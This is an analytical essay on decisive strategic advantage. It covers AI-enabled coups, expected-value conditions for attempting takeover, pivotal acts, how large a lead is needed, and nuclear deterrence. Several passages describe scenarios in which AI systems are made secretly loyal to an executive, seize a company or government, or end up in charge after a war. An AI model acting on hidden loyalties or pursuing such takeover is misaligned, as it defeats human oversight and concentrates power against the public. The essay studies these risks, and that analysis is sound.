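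Philosophers have a parallel in a crystal glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it. Until then it is as fragile as any other glass, but it would not break if struck. A president's command of the army can likewise last only until the president gives an illegal order. In a 2009 criticism of dispositional theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Randolph Clarke argues that if something outside a person's control would stop them whenever they tried to act, it is not up to them whether they exercise the capacity they have. By that standard, a leader whose troops would refuse the order has no DSA, however strong the troops are.

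Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar base *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) on this dependence. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They write that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, so the resignations delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they caused an outcry that contributed to his fall.

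A plan's chance of success can depend heavily on how many people must obey. Suppose a plan fails unless all of 100 people obey, and each has a 99 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that they all obey is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If machines that never refuse replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, even though the leader is no more popular and the remaining people are no more willing to obey.

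In practice, a soldier's decision to join a coup depends on what they expect other soldiers to do. According to Forethought, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Soldiers have good reason to refuse if they expect the rest of the army to refuse, but they may go along with a coup if they think it has already succeeded. Plotters also don't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

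Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove a leader's need for cooperation in several ways:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and an army under pressure from a foreign rival might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if an order was illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** The chief executive of an AI company might replace its engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until armed forces bought machines that such systems had designed.
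- **Exclusive access.** A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a political campaign or hack the robots that an army had already deployed.

After a coup, the new rulers could replace striking workers and eventually their own supporters, so they would no longer need to keep anyone content. The report is mainly about seizing a single country, but it adds that if rapid AI progress gave one country extreme dominance over the others, whoever seized that country could effectively control the rest of the world.

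The argument depends on technology that did not exist when it was written, and two of the three routes also require governments or armies to deploy AI widely. Armed forces are normally cautious about weapons that might turn on them. The prediction that competition between states will wear down this caution is plausible but hard to verify in advance.

Developers could also preserve the check by building it into the machines. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, buying it from several suppliers, dividing command of it among many officers, and fitting autonomous weapons with a shutdown switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. But it is hard to specify when an AI should refuse. Officials may not trust a weapon to decide whether an order is lawful, and a leader with a capable AI adviser could prepare a legal justification that the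 weapon would accept. A machine that can refuse orders might also do so for bad reasons. AI would remove the need for human cooperation, but whether orders could still be refused depends on how people design and buy it.

A small group might also gain the cooperation of a large institution without replacing anyone. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism, and perhaps some underhand methods, rather than by war. Usually, AI systems that the company built or bought would already have taken over the company. The government's soldiers would then be obeying what they took to be lawful orders, so they would see no reason to refuse.

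This is another reason to leave political will out of the definition. A democracy's will is reasonably predictable as long as its leaders need thousands of people to agree with them. If they come to need only a handful, predicting what the country would never do means judging the character of a few individuals, and we may not yet know who they will be.

### When an attempt pays

Whoever makes the decision has to compare a gamble with the alternative. Let W be the value to the actor of winning, F the value of trying and failing, and H the value of holding back. If the actor thinks it would win with probability *p*, then the expected value of an attempt is *p*W + (1 − *p*)F. An attempt pays when this is greater than H. Rearranging gives

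*p* > (H − F) / (W − F)

as long as the actor prefers winning to failing. The fraction shows how far holding back lies along the way from failure to victory. The units don't matter, because multiplying all three values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the fraction unchanged.

If failing is worth F = 0 and winning is worth W = 100, an actor that values holding back at H = 60 should try only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If it is almost as happy with the present as it would be ruling the world, so that H = 99, it needs a chance above 99 per cent. If it has very little to lose, so that H = 5, any chance above 5 per cent is enough.

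A DSA is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an attempt. Suppose that a DSA requires a 90 per cent chance of success. An actor with a 95 per cent chance has a DSA but will hold back if H = 99. An actor with a 10 per cent chance is far from having one, but attempting is still the better choice if H = 5. Sotala's two AI systems, each racing to strike before the other, are in the second position because waiting is likely to mean defeat.

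Kokotajlo's two reasons for not trying affect different parts of the formula. A cautious holder may regard failure as far worse than I have just assumed. With H = 60 and W = 100, lowering F from 0 to −300 raises the required chance from 60 to 90 per cent. An ethical holder may value winning less because of what it would have to do to win. If it values winning at 50 and holding back at 60, with F back at 0, the required chance is 120 per cent, so no chance of success is high enough. Some moral objections do not fit the formula. A person who thinks that conquest is forbidden whatever the consequences would refuse however high W was.

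With the same formula, we can infer something about an actor's values from its choices. In Grace's reading group, a participant called Larks considered an American bid for world domination after 1945 with a 50 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of ending in destruction. Larks thought that the United States would probably have declined. If so, it valued the world as it was at more than halfway up from destruction to hegemony. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* similarly observes that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that states will rarely if ever risk all their territory to gain another 10 per cent.

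The territorial gamble would be unattractive even to a state that valued each square kilometre equally. With F = 0, H = 100 and W = 110, the state would need at least a 91 per cent chance of success. The investor's reluctance needs a further explanation, because an even chance of doubling one's money breaks even on average. The usual one is that the second million is worth less to its owner than the first. If value rises with the square root of wealth, for example, the investor needs about a 71 per cent chance of winning. Both the magazine and Larks suggest that an AI might not share this aversion to risk, which would make it more willing to gamble at the same odds.

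An actor that refuses a gamble at poor odds may still accept it at better ones. If its threshold is a 60 per cent chance of success, it will behave peacefully at 20 per cent and attempt a takeover at 70 per cent, with no change in its values. Forethought similarly suggests that leaders may contemplate seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so that safeguards could work by preventing the opportunity from arising. Past restraint is good evidence of future restraint only if the actor had a serious chance of winning when it declined.

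Here *p* is the actor's own estimate of its chances, whereas the schema uses the real chance, so an overconfident actor may start a hopeless war. H is also an estimate, and it has to include the later effects of holding back. Waiting may let the actor try next year with better odds, or it may give a competitor time to catch up. Pimpale expects the risk of a competitor catching up to matter more. An actor that is willing to use a DSA and nearly certain of success has a strong incentive to take the first workable opportunity, since there may not be another.

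### Ways of using it

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could try to rule the world, leave the advantage unused, threaten others with it, or use it only to stop rival AI projects. These options have different rewards and risks, so an actor that rejects one may still choose another.

The holder of a DSA might not use it and might carry on as before, trading with other countries and obeying its treaties. Full restraint also requires the holder to act in ways that let others believe it will not attack. A government that secretly had a DSA and ignored it would harm nobody, but its rivals might still attack if they discovered the advantage.

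**Threats.** A holder can demand anything from a trade concession to complete surrender. If it demands surrender and the others give in, it takes over without a war. Only what Pimpale calls a public capability can be used to make threats, because a threat reveals the weapon behind it. The owner of a covert capability must either attack or keep quiet, which is why Pimpale expects covert capabilities to cause more harm.

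**Halting rival projects.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, coined the term *pivotal act* for using a decisive strategic advantage in this way. As Pimpale describes it, the holder uses an aligned AI, one that pursues its operators' goals, to stop all competing and potentially unsafe AI projects without asking anyone's permission, and so secures a good future. The reasoning is that good behavior by the most careful project is not enough if any other project could build an AI that destroys humanity.

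Sebastian Hagen, a participant in Grace's reading group, described how limited such an intervention might be. An AI could block existential catastrophes and otherwise let human affairs continue normally. If it found a dangerous project, it could sabotage the project's hardware or contain the system the project produced, without attacking any people. Hagen thought words such as "containment" and "interdiction" suited this better than "war".

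A pivotal act could carry much the same risk of retaliation as conquest, because a state that believes its survival depends on AI could respond to the destruction of its data centres as it would to an invasion. One act would not be enough if people could rebuild what it destroyed. To keep every dangerous project stopped, the holder would have to go on monitoring computers all over the world and punishing those who broke its ban, which would give it some of the powers of a world government. The plan also assumes that the holder's AI is aligned. If it isn't, its makers will have used it to remove other projects that might have helped to stop it.

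A holder that chose to rule might govern the world directly, appointing officials and collecting taxes, or leave existing governments in place and overrule them when it wished. Hagen observed that a singleton could keep ultimate power and interfere very little with the rest of society. Outsiders might find it hard to distinguish such a ruler from a holder that had only halted its rivals, until the ruler and the rest of society wanted different things.

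Because these options compete with one another, a holder has to compare each of them with the best alternative. The following values are invented, but they show how this can change the decision:

| Use | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 60 |
| Threats | 80% | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Halting rival projects | 70% | 80 | 20 | 62 |
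| Rule | 65% | 100 | 0 | 65 |

If the only alternative were to do nothing, this holder would try to rule the world, since 65 is more than 60. But threats are worth 70 to it, mainly because a failed threat would leave it much better off than a failed conquest. This raises H in the formula from 60 to 70, so the holder would need more than a 70 per cent chance of success before trying to rule.

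## How far ahead an actor would have to be

How worried people should be about a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends a good deal on how large a lead it takes. Almost any front-runner might get one if a few months' lead is enough, but probably nobody will if it takes a century. The best-known estimate is from Kokotajlo (2019). *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* estimates that a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough, even if AI progress was gradual and many projects shared in it. In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his argument that somebody might well keep such a lead, but he stood by the estimate.

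Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a DSA at 30 per cent or more, even in a slow takeoff. Many people at the time thought a slow takeoff ruled out a DSA, because inventions would spread through trade and theft, other projects would always be close behind, and coalitions would form against the front-runner. They often cited Paul Christiano, who expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this forecast for the sake of argument when he made his estimate.

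### Thirty years in the industrial age

His argument starts from the claim that since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to take over the world. No country has ever been thirty years ahead of all the others, so he compares strong countries with the world as it was thirty years earlier. For this he borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which the gap between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. A player 400 points ahead should win about nine games in ten:

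chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) ≈ 91%

Kokotajlo guesses that the Axis powers of 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them about a 15 per cent chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thinks the strongest state has had a similar lead over the world of thirty years earlier several times in the last three centuries.

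His evidence comes mostly from weapons and empires. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer ones would keep shooting down the older ones until they ran out of ammunition. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not opposed it.

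Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his evidence is uneven. A new type of ship may beat an old fleet in battle and still be unable to guard every port in the world. The German comparison also leaves out supplies. An army sent back to 1910 would find nobody able to make its spare parts or refine enough fuel for its tanks. But a country that had pulled thirty years ahead in its own time would have built the factories and refineries it needed, so this is more of a problem for the thought experiment than for the claim. Such a country could quite plausibly have beaten everyone else's armed forces, though it is less clear whether it could then have governed those countries.

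### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo's next step is to assume that the lead an actor needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If technology advances ten times faster than it did in the industrial age, three years bring as much change as thirty did then, and if it advances a hundred times faster, 0.3 years do:

30 years / 10 = 3 years

30 years / 100 = 0.3 years, or a little under four months

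This assumption is reasonable if everything that wins wars speeds up together, but less so if research speeds up and construction does not. A country with designs thirty years ahead of its rivals' has no advantage on the battlefield until it has built the weapons, trained people to use them and put them where they are needed. If that takes two years however good the designs are, a four-month lead would end long before it mattered. Christiano's forecast was about the whole economy, including factories, so Kokotajlo could reasonably make the assumption when replying to him, but other people's forecasts may not support it.

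Historical data could in principle test the assumption. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that it might be better to measure the necessary lead in ideas instead of years. He added that the best confirmation would be data showing that the number of years needed for a DSA had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year. He had no such data, and called his model "a bit janky".

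### The conquistadors

Measuring a lead in years of technology leaves out how well the leader uses the technology. In a separate essay, Kokotajlo uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force with only moderately better technology can sometimes take over a large region very quickly.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an empire of several million people whose capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him, but later had to fight his way out of the city with heavy losses. He returned the next year and captured it. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, the Inca emperor Atahualpa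 had about 40,000 men nearby when he went to meet the Spaniards, and felt he had little to fear. They ambushed him and collected an enormous ransom, but still executed him.

A participant in Grace's reading group had already offered these conquests as examples of a DSA in 2014. Others replied that it was not a few hundred men against millions, because many local people who resented their rulers joined the Spaniards, and because the Spaniards brought diseases to which they were immune.

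According to Kokotajlo, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards were roughly 1 per cent of the army that took the city. He thinks the comparison with AI still holds because, as he wrote in a later comment in the reading group, an AI would have allies too. He suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which had an AI as its strategic adviser, and that the AI would somehow be in charge when the war ended.

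Disease is harder to set aside. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox became a factor. He also cites a third case, in which disease played no part. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against states that sometimes had more cannon than he did. But Afonso wanted ports and left the empires behind them standing, so none of the three cases shows a small force overthrowing an empire without the help of an epidemic.

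Kokotajlo thinks better technology helped cause the conquests but wasn't enough by itself. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest, while their opponents had never met anything like it. He concludes that an AI might not need godlike technology either, only about as big an advantage in cunning over its opponents as Cortés had over his.

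If he is right, an actor might need less than a thirty-year technological lead, but it would need opponents who did not understand what they were facing. While Cortés was conquering Mexico, Spain was also at war with France but did not conquer it. The French already knew about horses, cannon and hostage-taking. A DSA is an advantage over everyone, including the best-informed rivals, so the conquistadors did not have one.

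A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested a rough upper limit on the lead an actor would need: an AI that controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by direct force, without persuasion or surprise. The conquistadors show that skilled actors have occasionally won with far less than half of the resources, but three cases from one generation are not enough to show how often that happens.

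### Keeping ideas secret

Even if a three-year lead is enough, a common objection is that a project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined to get one. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards its discoveries, and every project can use all the published ones. The project that has hoarded the most can then use more ideas than any other, even though the others together discover far more, because it has its own hoard as well as everything they publish.

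The model works only if the leader can keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would not become ten times more common just because research became ten times faster, since the people and institutions would be much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also observes that AI companies often go years without making a profit, and DeepMind had never made one when he was writing.

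During the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep its new machines from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI project would keep its secrets better, because it has fewer to guard than an entire economy and needs to guard them for years instead of decades. He expects coalitions to be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a small number of gifted people talking to one another. If a coalition did succeed, it would in effect be another project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

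In his sketch of a possible slow takeoff, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. One is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He writes that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers of 10 and 100 give only 5 to 50 years. For six months to equal thirty years, progress would have to be sixty times faster, so the scenario needs a speed-up well above the bottom of Christiano's range.

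### Ideas and years

Kokotajlo acknowledged a more serious mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the *clock-time lead*, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. When progress speeds up, the follower covers the same number of ideas in less time, so the clock-time lead shrinks even if the lead in ideas stays the same.

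He explains it with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds ahead of the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same happens with projects if each one hoards everything and relies on its own discoveries. A three-year lead would then remain three years as progress sped up, and would become decisive, as Kokotajlo had originally assumed.

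Now suppose that 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. The wind speeds up both cars at the same moment, even though the second is further back on the ramp. The distance between them hardly changes, but they are soon going so fast that the second car covers that distance in a fraction of a second. Published research acts like the wind, because every project gets it at the same time.

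An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year, all from published work, and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. A decisive lead at this pace would be thirty years, or 3,000 ideas. Progress then becomes ten times faster, so the public pool grows by 1,000 ideas a year. For two years, the leader also gains 100 ideas a year that it keeps to itself.

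| | Before the speed-up | Just after it | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas per year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Leader's lead in time | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |
| Decisive lead in ideas | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Decisive lead in time | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |

The leader is now 500 ideas ahead, up from 300, but its lead in time has fallen from three years to six months, and it needs three years for a DSA. The speed-up made both its lead and the lead it needs ten times shorter, so it brought the leader no closer. The 200 extra ideas did bring it closer, but they were a small part of the 2,700 it had lacked.

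To reach 3,000 ideas in those two years, the leader would have to find 1,350 a year by itself, more than everyone else publishes. This is very close to the objection Kokotajlo set out to answer. A project can lead without finding more ideas than the rest of the world, but it may have to find more to get far enough ahead quickly.

Kokotajlo concluded that if one project makes only a small share of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century. A leading company has some advantages that might help it keep its lead: it attracts talent and investment, its users supply it with data, and it can lobby for rules that keep out competitors. But if it keeps its inventions to itself, it gives up the money it could have earned by selling them, and a competitor that does sell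 may overtake it.

He also thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. The example gives little support for this. If the world finds 1,000 ideas a year and the leader keeps 300 of them to itself, its lead takes two years to grow from 300 to 900 and nine years to grow from 300 to 3,000. Thirty per cent would be enough only if the leader's ideas helped it find more ideas, so that its share of all progress kept rising. Kokotajlo's models allow for this feedback, which the example leaves out. How strong the feedback would be is unsettled, because it is the same question as how explosive a takeoff would be.

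The correction makes a DSA harder, but not impossible, to reach in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo still thought one was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier industrial change, because leaks and spying might not speed up as much as AI research. The correction would hardly apply in a fast takeoff inside one project, since nearly all the acceleration would come from the project's own work.

### Companies and states

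Christiano accepted that a major world power might gain a DSA, but he did not think it plausible for a company. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes his remark that such a power might pull ahead technologically and eventually "be able to win a war handily", and that faster progress would let this happen in less time.

His reasons are partly about size. Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that becoming 1,000 times more productive would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A thousandfold increase would bring the team to a trillion dollars, and the world spent nearly two trillion on its armed forces in 2014. Another participant objected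 that a project might only need to overcome those armed forces, or could steal what others made. Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate a very rich company's assets than that the company would rob the world and get away with it.

He allowed for an exception if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world. A company that had owned 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent of their total value. But the change would have to be fast and unexpected, because otherwise investors and governments would bid for the same resources beforehand.

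A state has advantages over a company. It already has an army, and nobody can lawfully confiscate its laboratories. It can also keep its inventions to itself without going bankrupt, because it can tax the companies that sell theirs.

Kokotajlo replies that the company need not fight the state, because it could capture the government from within through lobbying and activism. Cortés did something similar when he ruled Tenochtitlán through its captive emperor. On this view, a company needs a different kind of lead over its own government than a country needs over its rivals. The company would have to be better at persuasion and politics than the people who might stop it. But capturing a government gives the company control of only one country, so it gets a DSA only if that country has one or can then gain one. Christiano's doubt about companies and his concession about major powers could therefore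 both be right, and a company could still end up with a DSA.

### A lead in models and a lead in power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether even a state could get far enough ahead. They number the capability levels of the best AI systems from 1 upwards. They suggest that people who favour a race seem to imagine a level at which AI gives its owner a DSA over anyone one level behind. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level. A state with a system at level 30 might dominate one whose best system is at level 15, while a rival at level 29 would be safe.

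Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why rivals might stay at level 29. If each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also train their own systems on the answers of the leader's system (distillation), or steal that system by copying its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They expect reaching level four or five to take much longer than a few months. A rival that feared a DSA might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

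In 2025, a real race did not seem to have begun. Researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and between countries, and developers published the weights of many advanced models for anyone to download. As long as that continues, a large part of AI progress will help competitors generally, not just the actor in the lead.

They acknowledge that none of this is conclusive, since AI might improve a developer's defences against theft, and better algorithms might let a leader improve its systems without much more computing power. They add that an intelligence explosion could open a large gap in capability, but would leave less time for caution, making people more likely to lose control of the leading system. If that happened, the AI might hold the advantage, but no state would.

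Their conclusion about incentives is somewhat too strong. They model the race as a game in which two states each decide whether to race. At first, racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a race between both 2, and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a DSA. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But a state still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back (3 either way), and better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Doubts about a DSA therefore weaken the case for racing in this game, but do not remove it without their further argument that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

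A clear lead in AI systems does not immediately give an actor a lead in power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI would be slow to produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. The thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's first premise belonged to an entire country with its shipyards, steelworks and trained crews, whereas a company whose best model is a year ahead has that lead in only one product.

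The gap between models can also understate the gap in power. A developer may keep its best system for its own use, so outsiders compare only the systems it has released. And if two states have equally good systems, one with ten times as many computers is stronger because it can run ten times as many copies. So it would be a mistake to compare the few months that may separate two companies' models directly with Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, because his range applies to everything that wins a war.

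### Nuclear retaliation

For a state, the most serious obstacle is that its main rivals have nuclear weapons. A country can deter an attacker with better technology as long as it has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, object that a confrontation between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and is willing to run a higher risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the economies of the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has not been able to make Russia or North Korea give way on matters those countries consider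 vital.

These margins are much larger than the leader in an AI race has in most forecasts, at least in the early years. If a thousandfold economic advantage does not allow one state to dominate another, the leader would have to be far enough ahead in the particular abilities that would prevent retaliation, not just ahead in general.

An attacker could try to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, block the order to launch them, or intercept them in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that AI would help with all of these but would probably not make any of them reliable. States have spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher so that no single method of attack can disable them all. If an arsenal has three parts, and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of completely disabling each one, its chance of disabling all three is only 73 per cent. Coates's doubts about a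 DSA rest on the same kind of difficulty.

Rivals would also respond, often cheaply. A state that can't build an advanced AI system can still move its launchers more often, hide them better and build decoys. So its safety depends less on how far behind it is in AI than on how quickly it can adapt. Winter-Levy describes the critical question as whether AI progresses faster than threatened states can adapt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leader needs ten months to turn a breakthrough into working forces. If its rival notices the breakthrough after three months and needs another four to protect its arsenal, the leader never has a chance to strike. If the rival needs twelve months instead of four, the leader has five months in which it could strike.

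People who expect AI to undermine deterrence reply that the odds of disabling the different parts of an arsenal are not independent. A general advance in analysing information might help an attacker against all of them at once, and the chance of disabling them all would then be closer to 90 per cent than to 73. They also argue that partial successes can add up. If a first strike destroys 95 per cent of 400 warheads and defences stop 90 per cent of the remainder, two get through.

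Strategists disagree about whether two is few enough, which is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters unless an attacker can be very confident of destroying everything. Supporters of *damage limitation*, long American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On their view, AI could change what a state dares to do long before it makes a perfect strike possible.

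The most important reply is that in a fast takeoff, the leader might develop new methods faster than its rivals could find countermeasures. Lalwani agrees that this "could really change the calculus". The rivals might not even know that they needed to respond. They would see the leader building large-scale defences, but might not see that it had become much better at interpreting the intelligence it already collected. Aschenbrenner's belief that a lead of months could be decisive depends on a rapid takeoff for much the same reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, also think that AI could weaken deterrence by making weapons easier to find and giving decision-makers less time. Their main concern is that this could cause a nuclear war, which both sides would lose.

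There is little direct evidence for either side. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that armed forces have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure the effect. He expects a great deal to depend on how much states trust their second-strike forces. States that doubt them may take risks with AI, such as automating their warnings of attack, that make accidental war more likely. A leader could therefore weaken deterrence by convincing its rivals that it was about to have a DSA, even if it was no closer to having one.

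Horowitz also observes that people tend to expect too much of a new technology early on, and that it may later work better than they believe. The actor in the lead could therefore start a nuclear war early on because it trusted a system that did not work, or later have a DSA but doubt that the system would work.

Winter-Levy expects some delay even in a fast takeoff, because governments are slow to adopt new technology. They would have to test it, change their plans and persuade a leader to risk the country on something nobody can rehearse. A four-month lead, the low end of Kokotajlo's range, could run out while officials were still checking that it was real.

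## Whether people and states would use such an advantage

The best historical test of whether people would use a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from its first atomic test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The United States did not try to impose its rule on the rest of the world in those four years. This is weak evidence of restraint if the United States could not have succeeded anyway.

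### The nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

The American nuclear arsenal was tiny at first. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official figures, which had been secret for more than forty years. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | Bombs, official figure | Combined explosive power (megatons) | Bombs, Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
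| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official series is probably more reliable. It comes from the department whose predecessors built the weapons, and the Pentagon still referred to it for the early years in *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). Both series show a very small arsenal until 1947 and rapid growth afterwards.

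Each of the early bombs had about the power of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The United States built 123 of them in 1949 alone, so it had both a monopoly and a large arsenal for only about a year. It also had few aircraft and crews that could deliver the bombs. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, asked a committee what an atomic air offensive could achieve. In May 1949 the committee concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war.

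In 1946 the American government offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented at the United Nations, an international agency would have taken control of them. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto over penalties for breaking the rules. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed because Stalin saw that America's allies on the Council could easily outvote him. Another problem was that the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors first and trust the Americans to disarm later.

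Other people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester sets out the case for *preventive war*, which here meant attacking the Soviet Union before it could build hydrogen bombs and use them in a later war. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Kenneth Blackwell's review of the book, lists the advocates Quester discusses, starting with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. The others include Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project.

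Russell's main aim was to make a third world war with hydrogen bombs impossible. He wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only one side had the bomb, and he would have been prepared to carry out the threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-sided war would have killed 5 million people and a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 500 million. If the first war was certain to prevent the second, it would save lives on average as long as the chance of the second war without it was more than 1 per cent. A one-sided war was no longer possible once the Soviet Union could retaliate, and Quester thinks Russell's later support for accommodation with the Soviet Union may have been consistent with his earlier position.

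But a preventive war might not have prevented a later one. According to Blackwell, Quester thought that even a preventive war would have been much less than a permanent solution. A defeated Soviet Union could have started again in secret, and other countries could have built their own bombs. To prevent this, somebody would have had to inspect factories all over the world for decades. Russell's answer was a world government, which would have been a far larger undertaking than winning a war.

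The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans thought their country should never strike first. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured going to war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his speech.

### Restraint or inability

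According to Blackwell, Quester explains the absence of a war by arguing that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The words "in cold blood" matter because the United States had just destroyed two Japanese cities, though in a war that Japan had started. Quester also recognises a difficulty in Russell's plan. Russell wanted the United States to make the threats because he thought it less imperialistic than the alternatives, but a country with such scruples would hardly consider destroying Soviet cities. Any holder of a DSA might face the same difficulty, since people have less reason to fear its threats if they trust it not to abuse its power.

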